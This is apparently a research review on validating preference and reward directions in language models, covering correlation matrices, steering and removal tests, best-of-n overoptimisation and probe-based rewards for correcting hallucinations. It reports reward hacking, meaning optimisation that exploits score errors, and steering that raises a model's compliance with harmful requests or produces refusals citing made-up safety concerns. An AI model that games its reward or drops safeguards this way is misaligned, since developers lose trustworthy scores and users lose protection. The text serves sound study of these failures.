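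The standard factor model also assigns each measure to only one trait, which is a weakness here. In the invented example, the preference direction correlates 0.50 with token count, whereas the length direction correlates only 0.18 with human ratings. This suggests that length enters the preference direction itself, so the developer would have to add that link to the model. Kearns interpreted one factor in benchmark results as a proxy for model size, and that factor disappeared once the statistical model included size explicitly. Length is just as easy to measure, so there is little reason not to include it explicitly too.

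### Matrices of models' personalities

The largest applications to language models measure the models' self-reported personalities rather than human preference, but they show what can go wrong with the method.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, about the same five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. To get enough variation, they repeated each questionnaire with 1,250 versions of the prompt, which described different people for the model to imitate. They required the correlation between a trait's scores on the two questionnaires to exceed its correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average.

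| Model | Same trait, other questionnaire | Lead over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

PaLM and Llama 2, which were not instruction-tuned, failed completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in a way that checking convergence alone would have missed. Its convergence was nearly as good as Flan-PaLM 62B's, but the absolute correlations between its scores for different traits averaged about 0.56.

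Both methods in that study were rating-scale questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two questionnaires is fairly close to the reliability end.

A newer study used methods that differ more from each other. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about behaviours typical of chatbots, gave it to the 25 models, and extracted five traits from their answers, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency towards caution and refusal). The scales had high internal consistency, with coefficients of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models. A panel of three language models rated all 2,500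 on the five traits, and people rated a sample of 300.

People and the panel agreed moderately about how each model behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings. Scores for the same intended traits correlated at −0.07 when the question format changed from agree-or-disagree statements to scenarios with four possible responses.

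Contreras also computed a matrix of correlations between its traits and those in a standard human personality questionnaire. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for 25 tests. This is weak evidence that the traits are distinct from human ones, because with only 25 models a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant even in a single test. A matrix for a preference direction would use replies as cases instead of models, so it could easily have many more cases and be much more precise.

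On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the automated panel's ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but it suggests that two automated measures can agree for reasons that people don't share. It would therefore be risky to validate a preference direction in such a matrix with a language model's ratings as the only outside measure.

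The other result is that the panel's verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated 0.44. Contreras interprets this difference as a bias in the panel. Part of the gap probably comes from noise in people's ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this raises their correlation with word count to about 0.79, so people may be far more sensitive to length than the uncorrected figure suggests.

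### Method variance in answers and ratings

Language models' answers to questionnaires contain a lot of method variance. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), factors extracted from these answers often reflect whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers the score, rather than the trait the item is about.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines 37 models that stood in for human survey respondents. It uses the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that two scales are hardly distinct, and a common upper limit is 0.85. On average, the models' answers exceeded this limit for 67% of the pairs of scales. Some models seemed to answer every scale from one general impression of the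 person they were imitating, such as "hardworking", much as in the halo effect.

A single ratio can also be too lenient, because it averages high correlations with low ones. In the invented example, preference and length have four correlations with each other: 0.55, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.18. Their average is 0.36. The measures of preference correlate at 0.35 and those of length at 0.90, which gives a geometric mean of 0.56. The ratio is therefore 0.64, well under the limit, even though the preference direction correlates more strongly with length than with human ratings.

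Human ratings need the same scrutiny. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a matrix for ratings of summaries, with raters as the methods and coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance as the traits. The human ratings it analysed did not separate these qualities cleanly. If the same people rate how much they like a reply and how positive it sounds, a halo effect could raise the correlation between the two ratings. The developer might then conclude that sentiment is a larger part of preference than it is, and accept a direction that depends on sentiment.

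### No complete matrix for a preference direction

Searches of preprints in December 2026 found no published multitrait-multimethod matrix for a preference direction. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses probes against validity criteria from several sciences, includes a matrix for standard probing and describes it as "entirely empty". It attributes this to researchers usually applying one method to one concept at a time.

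Researchers have published fragments of a multitrait-multimethod matrix for representation directions. Campbell and Fiske found two kinds of fragment in the psychology of their time, one trait measured by two methods and several traits measured by one method. Both kinds also exist for directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three kinds of direction to a single property. Huo and colleagues come closest to preference with their classifiers for six properties, but they used one method and reported the classifiers' accuracy rather than the correlations between their scores.

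*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures several traits with one method. The traits are six aspects of how a model represents its own situation, again not human preference. The probes' directions were nearly at right angles in all five models, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06 and a maximum of 0.25. The study concludes that the six aspects are structurally independent, but scores can still be correlated when cosines are low.

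The same study appears to show a strong method effect. The researchers modified prompts to bring out each aspect and computed the average change in activations for each modification. A single component explained 68 to 97% of the variance in those changes, probably because it reflected whether the prompt had been modified at all. Directions built from the average changes would therefore overlap heavily, whatever aspects they were supposed to measure. Preference directions could have the same problem if a developer creates the better and worse replies by prompting.

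*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for models' outputs and uses the same division into trait, method and error. Its table sorts nine existing metrics by trait and method but contains no correlations. Each method appears under only one trait, so the design doesn't allow comparisons between different traits measured by the same method.

A developer could build a complete matrix for a preference direction with existing tools. The raters should be different people from those who labelled the training pairs, because the labellers' quirks would otherwise inflate the agreement between the ratings and the direction. The length direction's 0.90 is weaker evidence of validity than it appears if the developer fitted that direction to token counts. Human ratings would be the main cost. In the invented example, about 400 independently sampled replies would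 give an 80% chance of detecting that the preference direction tracks length better than preference.

Campbell and Fiske consider two clearly different methods enough to demonstrate convergence. No fixed number of traits is enough to demonstrate discrimination, because a matrix can only show that a measure is distinct from the other traits in it. A direction that passed every test against length and sentiment could still measure confidence or agreement with the user, and testing for those would require adding rows for each.

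## What steering and removal show

A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains only correlations, so even a complete one can't show whether a model uses a direction. Showing that requires steering and removal. These test different claims, so a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

### Reading, steering and reliance

The table separates three claims about a direction that are easy to confuse.

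| Claim | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: scores along the direction predict a property | Accuracy on new examples | The scores may track a confound |
| Steering: pushing along the direction changes behaviour | Add a multiple of the direction, and compare with random directions of the same length | The push may have an effect that never occurs in normal use |
| Reliance: the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes | Remove the direction and check whether the property's normal effect shrinks | The model may get the same information from somewhere else |

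A direction's score can measure human preference even if steering along the direction has no effect and the model does not rely on it, just as an anxiety questionnaire can be valid although its total score does not cause anxiety. Steering and reliance matter when someone claims that the direction is how the model represents preference, or wants to use it to improve the model's replies. A standard reward model relies on its reward direction by design, because the score is its output, so the question of reliance arises mainly for probes on other language models.

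Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model relies on information about a property. Researchers remove that information from the activations and check whether the model behaves differently. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may recover the property from the remaining dimensions, so researchers repeatedly fit and remove directions until no linear probe does better than chance. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the method as a way to test whether a model uses the information it encodes.

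Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for polite replies and −1 for rude ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but later layers would make the output more polite if it rose. The direction d = (0.71, 0.71) gives polite replies a score of 0.71 and rude ones −0.71, so it distinguishes them perfectly. Adding 2d also steers the model toward politeness, because it raises the second coordinate by about 1.4. But the model doesn't rely on this direction when it processes ordinary text, because the first coordinate doesn't affect the output and the second stays at 0.

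Removal can mislead in the same way. Removing the direction turns the polite activation (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and the rude one (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate then differs between them, so the output changes even though the model never relied on the direction. A change in the output after removal is therefore weak evidence of reliance. It is more informative to check whether removal shrinks the property's normal effect and whether it keeps the activations within their normal range. In this example, removal moves them outside that range, because the second coordinate is normally 0.

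### The welfare-axis claim

Li and colleagues ran tests like these in an unusually thorough construct-validity study. They examined a direction for good and bad outcomes inside a language model, not human preference, but much of their design would also apply to preference directions.

The study tests an idea from *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026). That paper used reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours and penalises others, to train language models to move through mazes made of emoji. The models gained points for reaching a ruler, lost points for reaching a rolodex, and neither gained nor lost points for reaching a receipt. The researchers chose emoji with little emotional meaning, and got the same effects when they swapped which ones were rewarded.

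The researchers computed one direction from maze moves that led to rewarded tiles and another from moves that led to punished tiles. After training, the two directions were nearly opposite. Steering with them changed how positive and confident the model sounded, how often it backtracked and how often it refused requests. The effects also appeared in models that had never trained on the mazes. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference abstract of the same work, reports that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning.

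Han and colleagues conclude that training recruits an existing "functional welfare axis", which represents how well or badly things are going for the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. Their working definition requires that the axis track this property and that steering along it change the corresponding behaviour, but not that the model rely on it. The axis also tracked whether answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. This fits their interpretation, but a direction that represented only correctness would show the same pattern.

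### The same outcome with different histories

Li and colleagues built a maze in which they could vary what the model knew while keeping the outcome fixed. The model makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11 maze described in text. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carries it onto a tile that either adds or subtracts 15 points. In some runs, a message three moves earlier tells the model which tile is coming. Each of these runs is paired with one that has the same wind but no message.

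After the wind, the model reads either a number, such as +15, or a sentence saying that it gained or lost fifteen points. All the models could correctly identify whether they had gained or lost points. Li and colleagues defined their direction as the difference between the mean activations for good and bad outcomes. If the direction measures how good the outcome was, its scores should be similar for both wordings and should not depend on whether the model had been warned. The scores should also predict future points and influence the model's moves.

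The table shows how well the direction separated good from bad outcomes in new mazes, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance). The two wording columns cover runs that had no announcement, and the two history columns cover runs where the outcome was given as a number.

| Model | Fitted and tested on numbers | Fitted on numbers, tested on sentences | Fitted and tested with announcements | Fitted with announcements, tested without |
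|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.830 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.827 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.584 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.711 |

Li and colleagues summarise each comparison by the share of the advantage over chance that survives the change:

retained share = (AUC after the change − 0.5) / (original AUC − 0.5)

When the wording changed, Qwen3-4B retained about 0.87 of its advantage (0.148/0.170), and no model retained less under that change. This is good evidence of convergent validity in GPT-oss-20B, where the direction separates outcomes almost perfectly. The evidence is weaker in the other models because their advantages were small to begin with. Gemma's retained share was 1.61 from numbers to sentences but 0.37 from sentences to numbers, which suggests that its ratios are mostly noise.

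Changing the history reduced performance much more. Directions fitted to announced runs kept only 0.24 to 0.55 of their advantage on unannounced runs, although the model had read the same outcome in both. Part of this drop occurs because outcomes are harder to detect without an announcement, whichever direction is used. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction fitted to unannounced runs scores only 0.670 on them, while the direction transferred from announced runs scores 0.580. It is fairer to compare these two scores by how far each exceeds 0.5, which gives 0.080/0.170, or about 47%. The same calculation gives 51% for Qwen3-8B, 48% for GPT-oss-20B and slightly over 100% for Gemma. The history therefore matters in three of the four models, but less than one would conclude from the original ratios.

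Another experiment seems to show a larger effect of history. Li and colleagues replayed Qwen3-4B's announced runs but replaced each announcement with the one from the run with the opposite outcome. One move after the wind, this eliminated the average gap between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the sentence about where the wind had carried the model reduced the gap by only 18%. However, that sentence contained only coordinates, and these runs didn't include the change in points. Only the announcement identified the kind of tile that was coming, so a direction that tracked what the model believed had happened would give the same result.

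In models not yet trained on the maze, the predictions about future points mostly failed. Li and colleagues fitted a regression that used the model's position, its progress and the direction's score to predict the points still to come. They had decided in advance that the direction should supply at least 10% of the regression's explanatory power, but it supplied less than 4% in every model. If the direction tracks anticipated value, the gap between good and bad scores should grow as an announced outcome approaches. The gap grew in three of the four models and shrank in Gemma.

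### Steering that works and removal that doesn't

To steer by a realistic amount, Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement moved Qwen3-4B's score on average, then added the same shift to runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight random directions of equal length. The direction therefore has a specific effect on behaviour. But the bad announcement itself changed about 41% of moves, so adding the same shift in score changed less than a tenth as many.

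The effect of steering depends heavily on its size. Steering at three times the natural shift changed about 21% of moves, and at six times about 50%, while random directions at the largest size changed 3 to 4%. A researcher who tested only the largest size would have found a bigger effect than the announcement's and could easily have concluded that the announcement works through this direction.

Removing the direction tested that conclusion directly. Normally, Qwen3-4B's moves after a good announcement differed from those after a bad one 31.3% of the time. With the direction removed, they differed 30.3% of the time, and with a random direction removed, 31.4%. Removing the direction changed 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction, but it didn't make the model respond noticeably less to the announcement. Li and colleagues intervened only where the model chooses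 its move, in one layer or three. The announcement was still in the conversation, so later layers could have retrieved the information again. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the direction at those points, but it may use the direction elsewhere.

The result for Gemma was different. Its scores along the direction had a large constant part that was present whatever the outcome, and setting the whole component to zero changed about half of its moves. Li and colleagues therefore used a gentler version of removal, which replaces the score with its average m for unannounced runs:

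h′ = h − (d·h − m)d

Removing Gemma's direction reduced the difference between moves after good and bad announcements from about 51% to 45%, while removing a random direction left it near 51%. Gemma therefore seems to rely on its direction somewhat. The comparison also shows why removal should usually replace a score with its average instead of zero, since zero may be far from any value the model normally produces.

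A similar study of human preference could score the same reply at the end of two different conversations. If the user asked for a short answer in only one of them, the score should change, because the user wants something different. The score should not change just because an earlier message says the next reply will be excellent. Before running the test, the developer has to decide which parts of the conversation history are relevant.

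### What changed after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with the settings that Han and colleagues had used, and repeated the tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage retained across wordings | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Advantage retained from announced to unannounced runs | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Direction's share in predicting future points | 3.7% | 30.1% |
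| Moves changed by steering of natural size | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Share of the announcement's effect that removal at three layers eliminated | 1.8% | 19.3% |

After training, the direction predicts future points much better, and the model relies on it more. But its scores still depend on whether an announcement came first, so they don't measure the outcome alone. Li and colleagues note that this dependence is compatible with a broader idea of value that includes expectations. People can also feel differently about the same result depending on what they expected.

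After training, steering along the direction had less effect, but removal showed that the model relied on it more. Steering alone would have suggested that the direction had become less important. One likely reason steering had less effect is that the trained model was more consistent, so a small push was less likely to change a move. When the outcome was the same, announced and unannounced runs had identical sequences of moves 68% of the time, up from 30% before training.

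The increase in reliance is also partly relative, because the announcement had less influence on the trained model to begin with. But the absolute reduction from removal grew too, from 0.004 to 0.022 on a measure of the gap between choices after good and bad announcements. It is less certain how general the change is, because it comes from one training run. In a second run with a smaller batch size and a slower schedule, the direction's share in predicting future points reached only 8.8%, compared with 37.6% in the main run on the same kind of maze.

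The results are somewhat more favorable to the welfare-axis claim than the table suggests. At the last token of the prompt, a direction that Li and colleagues extracted with Han and colleagues' own procedure retained 0.75 of its advantage across histories after training, up from 0.22 before. The direction didn't transfer before or after training at the token where the model states its move.

### Steering a model's own choices

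Gilg and colleagues found a much larger steering effect with a direction for a model's own preferences between tasks, which shifted Gemma's choices from about 1% to about 99%. They pushed activations by at most 6% of their average size, and pushes of the same size in random directions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can steer choices, but the effect depended on the layer and the model.

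Their probe predicted preferences best at layer 32 of Gemma, but steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect outside layers 17 to 26. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, steered with a direction from layer 31 and shifted choices by only about 17%, even though the model was undecided on the pairs tested. The later study chose its steering layer by trying several on 50 pairs, which probably explains much of the improvement. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering produced no comparable change. So a developer can't use a probe's accuracy to choose where to steer, and a weak steering effect at one layer is poor evidence that a direction is meaningless.

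When both tasks were harmless, pushing one task's score down far enough made Gemma reject it every time, but pushing the score up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already valued most ordinary tasks highly, so there was little room for an increase. A human preference direction could behave similarly if a model's replies are already near the top of the scale, so an experiment that tried only to improve replies might miss a real effect.

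Another control varies which passage is steered. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents containing an ethical problem, such as a tip about an unannounced acquisition, and harmless versions without the problem. In the harmless versions, Gemma reported ethical issues 49% of the time when they pushed down the score of the passage where the problem would have been, but only 2% of the time when they pushed down a neutral passage of similar length. The effect therefore depended on what the steered text was about, which a general disruption of the model would not explain.

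None of these steering results shows that Gemma relies on the direction. If it does, removing the direction should bring Gemma's choices between liked and disliked tasks closer to even. If removal had no such effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all predicted the model's preferences, and removing one would leave the others in place. Amnesic probing addresses this problem by repeating the removal.

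### Steering with a hundred preference pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, come closer to human preference by building directions from preference pairs. They sampled 100 pairs about mathematics and 100 about programming, and computed differences of means at several layers and tokens. They selected one difference for each model and task and added it to the activations while the model wrote. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

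| Model | Maths: no steering | Maths: maths direction | Maths: code direction | Code: no steering | Code: code direction | Code: maths direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 31 | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Llama 3B | 62 | 70 | 57 | 60 | 67 | 56 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | 82 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 53 | 47 | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75 | 77 | 78 | 52 | 60 | 53 |

Every model improved on the task its direction was meant for. La Cava and Tagarelli also compared steering with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model's weights on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Steering did at least as well on both tasks in every model, even though they gave DPO up to 10,000 pairs. For Llama 8B on maths, building the direction took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

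Some of the gains are probably smaller than they look. La Cava and Tagarelli used shortened benchmarks with an average error of up to 2%, so OLMo's gain in maths could be noise. They also searched over samples of pairs, tokens, layers and steering strengths, and reported the best setting for each model. If they ran that search on the benchmark problems, part of the improvement comes from picking settings that happened to score well on those problems.

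A larger problem is that the directions may have little to do with preference. The chosen replies in the maths pairs were the correct ones, the programming pairs also aimed at correctness, and both benchmarks reward correct answers. The experiment shows that a direction built from correct and incorrect solutions can help a model produce correct solutions, but not that people would prefer the steered replies.

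One of La Cava and Tagarelli's examples shows how benchmark accuracy and human preference can differ. The question asks what percentage of a patient's 30 teeth a dentist fixes if he drills 4 and caps 7 more than he drills. He caps 11 and fixes 15 in total, so the answer is 50%. Llama 1B answers 86.67% without steering and 50% with it. To reach 50%, the steered model subtracts 4 and 11 from 30, which gives the number of teeth the dentist didn't fix, also 15. The benchmark counts the reply as correct, but a person who read the working might not like it much.

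Format may also contribute, because the maths benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly. A direction could raise the score by making replies follow a standard layout, without improving the mathematics. In OLMo, the code direction helped with maths slightly more than the maths direction did, which would make sense if both promoted orderly, step-by-step answers. But the code direction made maths worse in the two smallest Llama models, so a shared format can't explain all of these results.

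The strength of the steering also makes the results harder to interpret. La Cava and Tagarelli scaled each direction to the length of the average activation for chosen replies, then added 20 to 80% of the scaled vector. They also selected the difference that had the largest dot product with that average activation. This vector points partly in the same direction as the existing activations, so adding it partly just makes them larger. A suitable control would be a random vector with the same length and the same dot product with the average activation.

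La Cava and Tagarelli decided against removal because chosen and rejected replies often differ in only a few important tokens, and removing the difference would probably disrupt the model. They therefore did not test whether the model relies on the direction. If removal made the model worse at maths in general, that would suggest the direction contains something the model needs to solve problems, not just a preference between solutions.

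Researchers could separate preference from correctness by steering a model on questions it already answers correctly and asking people to choose between steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which. The replies would be equally correct, so a consistent preference for the steered ones would have to come from something else, such as clearer explanations or greater length.

### Testing the model's own components

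Researchers can also study reliance by switching off parts of the model instead of adding anything. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the output of one component at a time, such as an attention head, to zero and measure how much the model favours a specified reply over an alternative. If this preference is 2.0 normally and 1.5 with a component switched off, the component contributed 0.5. If it rises to 2.6, the component had been reducing the preference by 0.6. Their tasks include writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned in training.

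Some components raised the preference while others lowered it, often for the same input. Changing a single component sometimes reversed which reply the model gave. Training with DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but didn't always eliminate them.

A removal test could miss effects that cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 2 to the score along a direction and another subtracts 2 before the layer where researchers intervene. The net contribution is zero, so there is nothing to remove, but switching off either component would change the output. Switching off components also has a weakness, because an output of zero may be as unusual for a component as a score of zero was for Gemma's maze direction.

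### Checking what steering does to length and style

Steering can also reveal confounds in a preference direction. In the simplified model of quality and length, adding α times the biased direction raises the quality component by 0.8α and the length component by 0.6α. If the language model's replies reflect both changes, they become better and longer. People might prefer them for either reason, so a higher rating for steered replies is weak evidence that the direction contains anything besides length.

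In a stronger test, the developer would steer some replies with the preference direction and others with a length direction, adjusting the strengths until both sets have the same average length. If people still prefer the replies steered with the preference direction, that direction contains something they value besides length. The developer can run the same test for sentiment by using a sentiment direction and matching the two sets on how positive independent raters find them.

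Direct measurements of style suggest that side effects can be large. The directions that Han and colleagues extracted from mazes changed sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals together. In Gilg and colleagues' study, pushing Gemma's preference score up by 5% of the average activation size raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Pushing the score down by the same amount reduced Gemma's compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 70%.

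Counting refusals can also miss important differences in style. Pushing the score far enough in either direction sometimes made Gemma refuse ordinary requests. Refusals at the low end cited made-up safety concerns, while those at the high end described the task as beneath the model. Both kinds count equally toward the refusal rate, but a person reading them probably wouldn't see them as the same.

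Steering could also make a model sound better without making it more accurate. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises a related concern about the welfare axis, which tracks whether the model is succeeding but also affects its confidence and willingness to help. Increasing the model's position on this axis might make it behave as if it had succeeded when it is failing. A preference direction could have a similar effect if raters rewarded confidence. A developer can check for this by steering the model on questions it usually gets wrong. If its answers become more confident but no more accurate, people may like them more at first and less once they learn of the errors.

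## When outputs are selected or trained by the score

A direction can pass every test on ordinary replies and still work badly once a developer uses its scores to pick replies or train a model. Both uses favour replies with unusually high scores, and a test set of ordinary replies contains few of those.

### Picking the best of 64

This example uses the score 0.8q + 0.6l from the simplified model and assumes that quality q and length l, still independent, are normally distributed. A developer generates 64 independent replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, this winner scores 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Replies with a score of s have an average quality of 0.8s and an average length of 0.6s, so selection raises quality by about 1.9 standard deviations and length by about 1.4. Selecting by quality alone would raise quality by 2.3. Selecting by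 the biased score therefore achieves 80% of the possible improvement in quality, but the winners' average length exceeds the length of about 92% of ordinary replies.

That may be acceptable if people don't mind length. Suppose instead that replies far from the usual length put people off, so that how much they like a reply is

liking = q − 0.5l²

The score's correlation of 0.65 with liking on ordinary replies looks good. Length is uncorrelated with liking, because liking falls as much for very short replies as for very long ones, so a developer who checked only the correlation between length and liking would see no reason to worry about length. The table shows what happens when the developer picks the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets.

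| Candidates per prompt | Winner's score | Gain in quality | Gain in length | Gain in liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.87 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 0.86 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 3.41 | 2.56 | 0.30 |

Quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but liking peaks at around 64 candidates and then falls. Among outputs selected from 64 candidates, the correlation between score and liking is close to zero.

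Selection changes correlations even when length does no harm. Across many prompts, the score correlates 0.80 with quality among ordinary replies but only 0.52 among winners, the highest-scoring replies out of 64, because the winners' scores are all high and vary less. Quality and length are independent among ordinary replies but correlate at −0.64 among winners, because a winner of modest quality must have been long to win. A multitrait-multimethod matrix computed on winners would therefore look quite different from one computed on ordinary replies, although the direction is the same.

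So the developer has to validate the score again on selected replies, and a correlation may not be the best way to do it. The correlation should fall from 0.80 to 0.52 on these replies even if the score works as well as before. A blind comparison, in which people choose between the highest-scoring of 64 replies and the highest-scoring of 8, is more useful. If they prefer the one from the set of 8, the developer is selecting too strongly by the score.

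### Overoptimisation in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in a controlled setting. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those to select replies or train a language model, and checked the results against the large model's scores. The large model's scores first rose and then fell. For selecting the best of n replies, this formula fitted well:

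R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here R is the gain in the large model's score, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The quantity d² is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the language model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best of 64, d is about 1.8, and for best of 60,000 it is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

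They also worked out what happens when the score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normal with a mean of zero, replies with a score of x have an average true reward of

x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Dividing the score 0.8q + 0.6l by 0.8 gives q + 0.75l, so length acts as noise with a variance of 0.56, and quality accounts for 1/1.56, or 64%, of the total variance. The top-scoring output of 64 has a score of 2.93 on this scale, and 64% of that is 1.9, the same gain as before. Under this formula, stronger selection always increases the true reward, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Some other effect must appear at high scores, such as the penalty for extreme lengths in the example above.

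More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking from independent normal rewards with the help of M comparisons, and prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence the developer allows, and p the chance that a given reply is relevant to a new prompt. The reason for the limit is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they can't support a gain larger than the best relevant reply among those 2M would bring. Moving further from the original model than the data supports brings no further gain in this model, and risks exploiting errors in the score.

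In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and smaller ones learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain from selecting among up to 8,192 replies rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

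Both studies used a large reward model in place of people, so its scores defined preference, even if they favored longer outputs. The studies' labels also had no systematic bias relative to those scores, whereas human raters may share a bias that more labels won't correct.

Correcting for length doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. A model optimised to raise a score can exploit other errors in the score when longer outputs no longer raise it.

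### Rewarding a model for fixing its hallucinations

The most favourable evidence for training on internal scores concerns factual accuracy, which is much easier to check than general preference. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct hallucinations (false claims) in long answers about subjects such as medicine and law.

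They used four probes. One finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model reconsiders it and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it. The other two probes estimate whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. All four are small attention networks that combine information from many tokens, so their outputs are not projection scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels by searching the web to check about 5 million claims. It judged each claim twice and treated it as undecided if the verdicts differed.

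Prasad and colleagues combined the probes with separate judgements of the text, which they obtained by prompting the original Gemma. A response gets −0.2 if it is illegible, badly formatted or too long, and 0 if it is too vague or mentions the correction exercise. Only a response that passes these checks gets a reward based on the probe's estimate of whether it succeeded.

With the whole system running, hallucinations fell by 58%. The table splits the reduction into its three components, using averages over three evaluation runs.

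| Stage | Hallucinations left per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| Net errors resolved by those insertions | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the model making fewer false claims after it has seen its own earlier corrections. The untrained model with the same probes and insertions already had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so training and picking the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim together account for slightly less than half of the total reduction.

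Several design choices made it harder for the model to earn rewards without becoming more accurate. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not its activations. The legibility and substance checks kept nonsense and vagueness from raising the reward, and the rule against overlong responses limited padding.

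Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40. This was probably necessary, because after 60 training steps the model was properly retracting about half of the hallucinations that the probes caught but correcting under 3%. By step 360 it retracted 36% and corrected 17%, compared with 13% and 4% before training.

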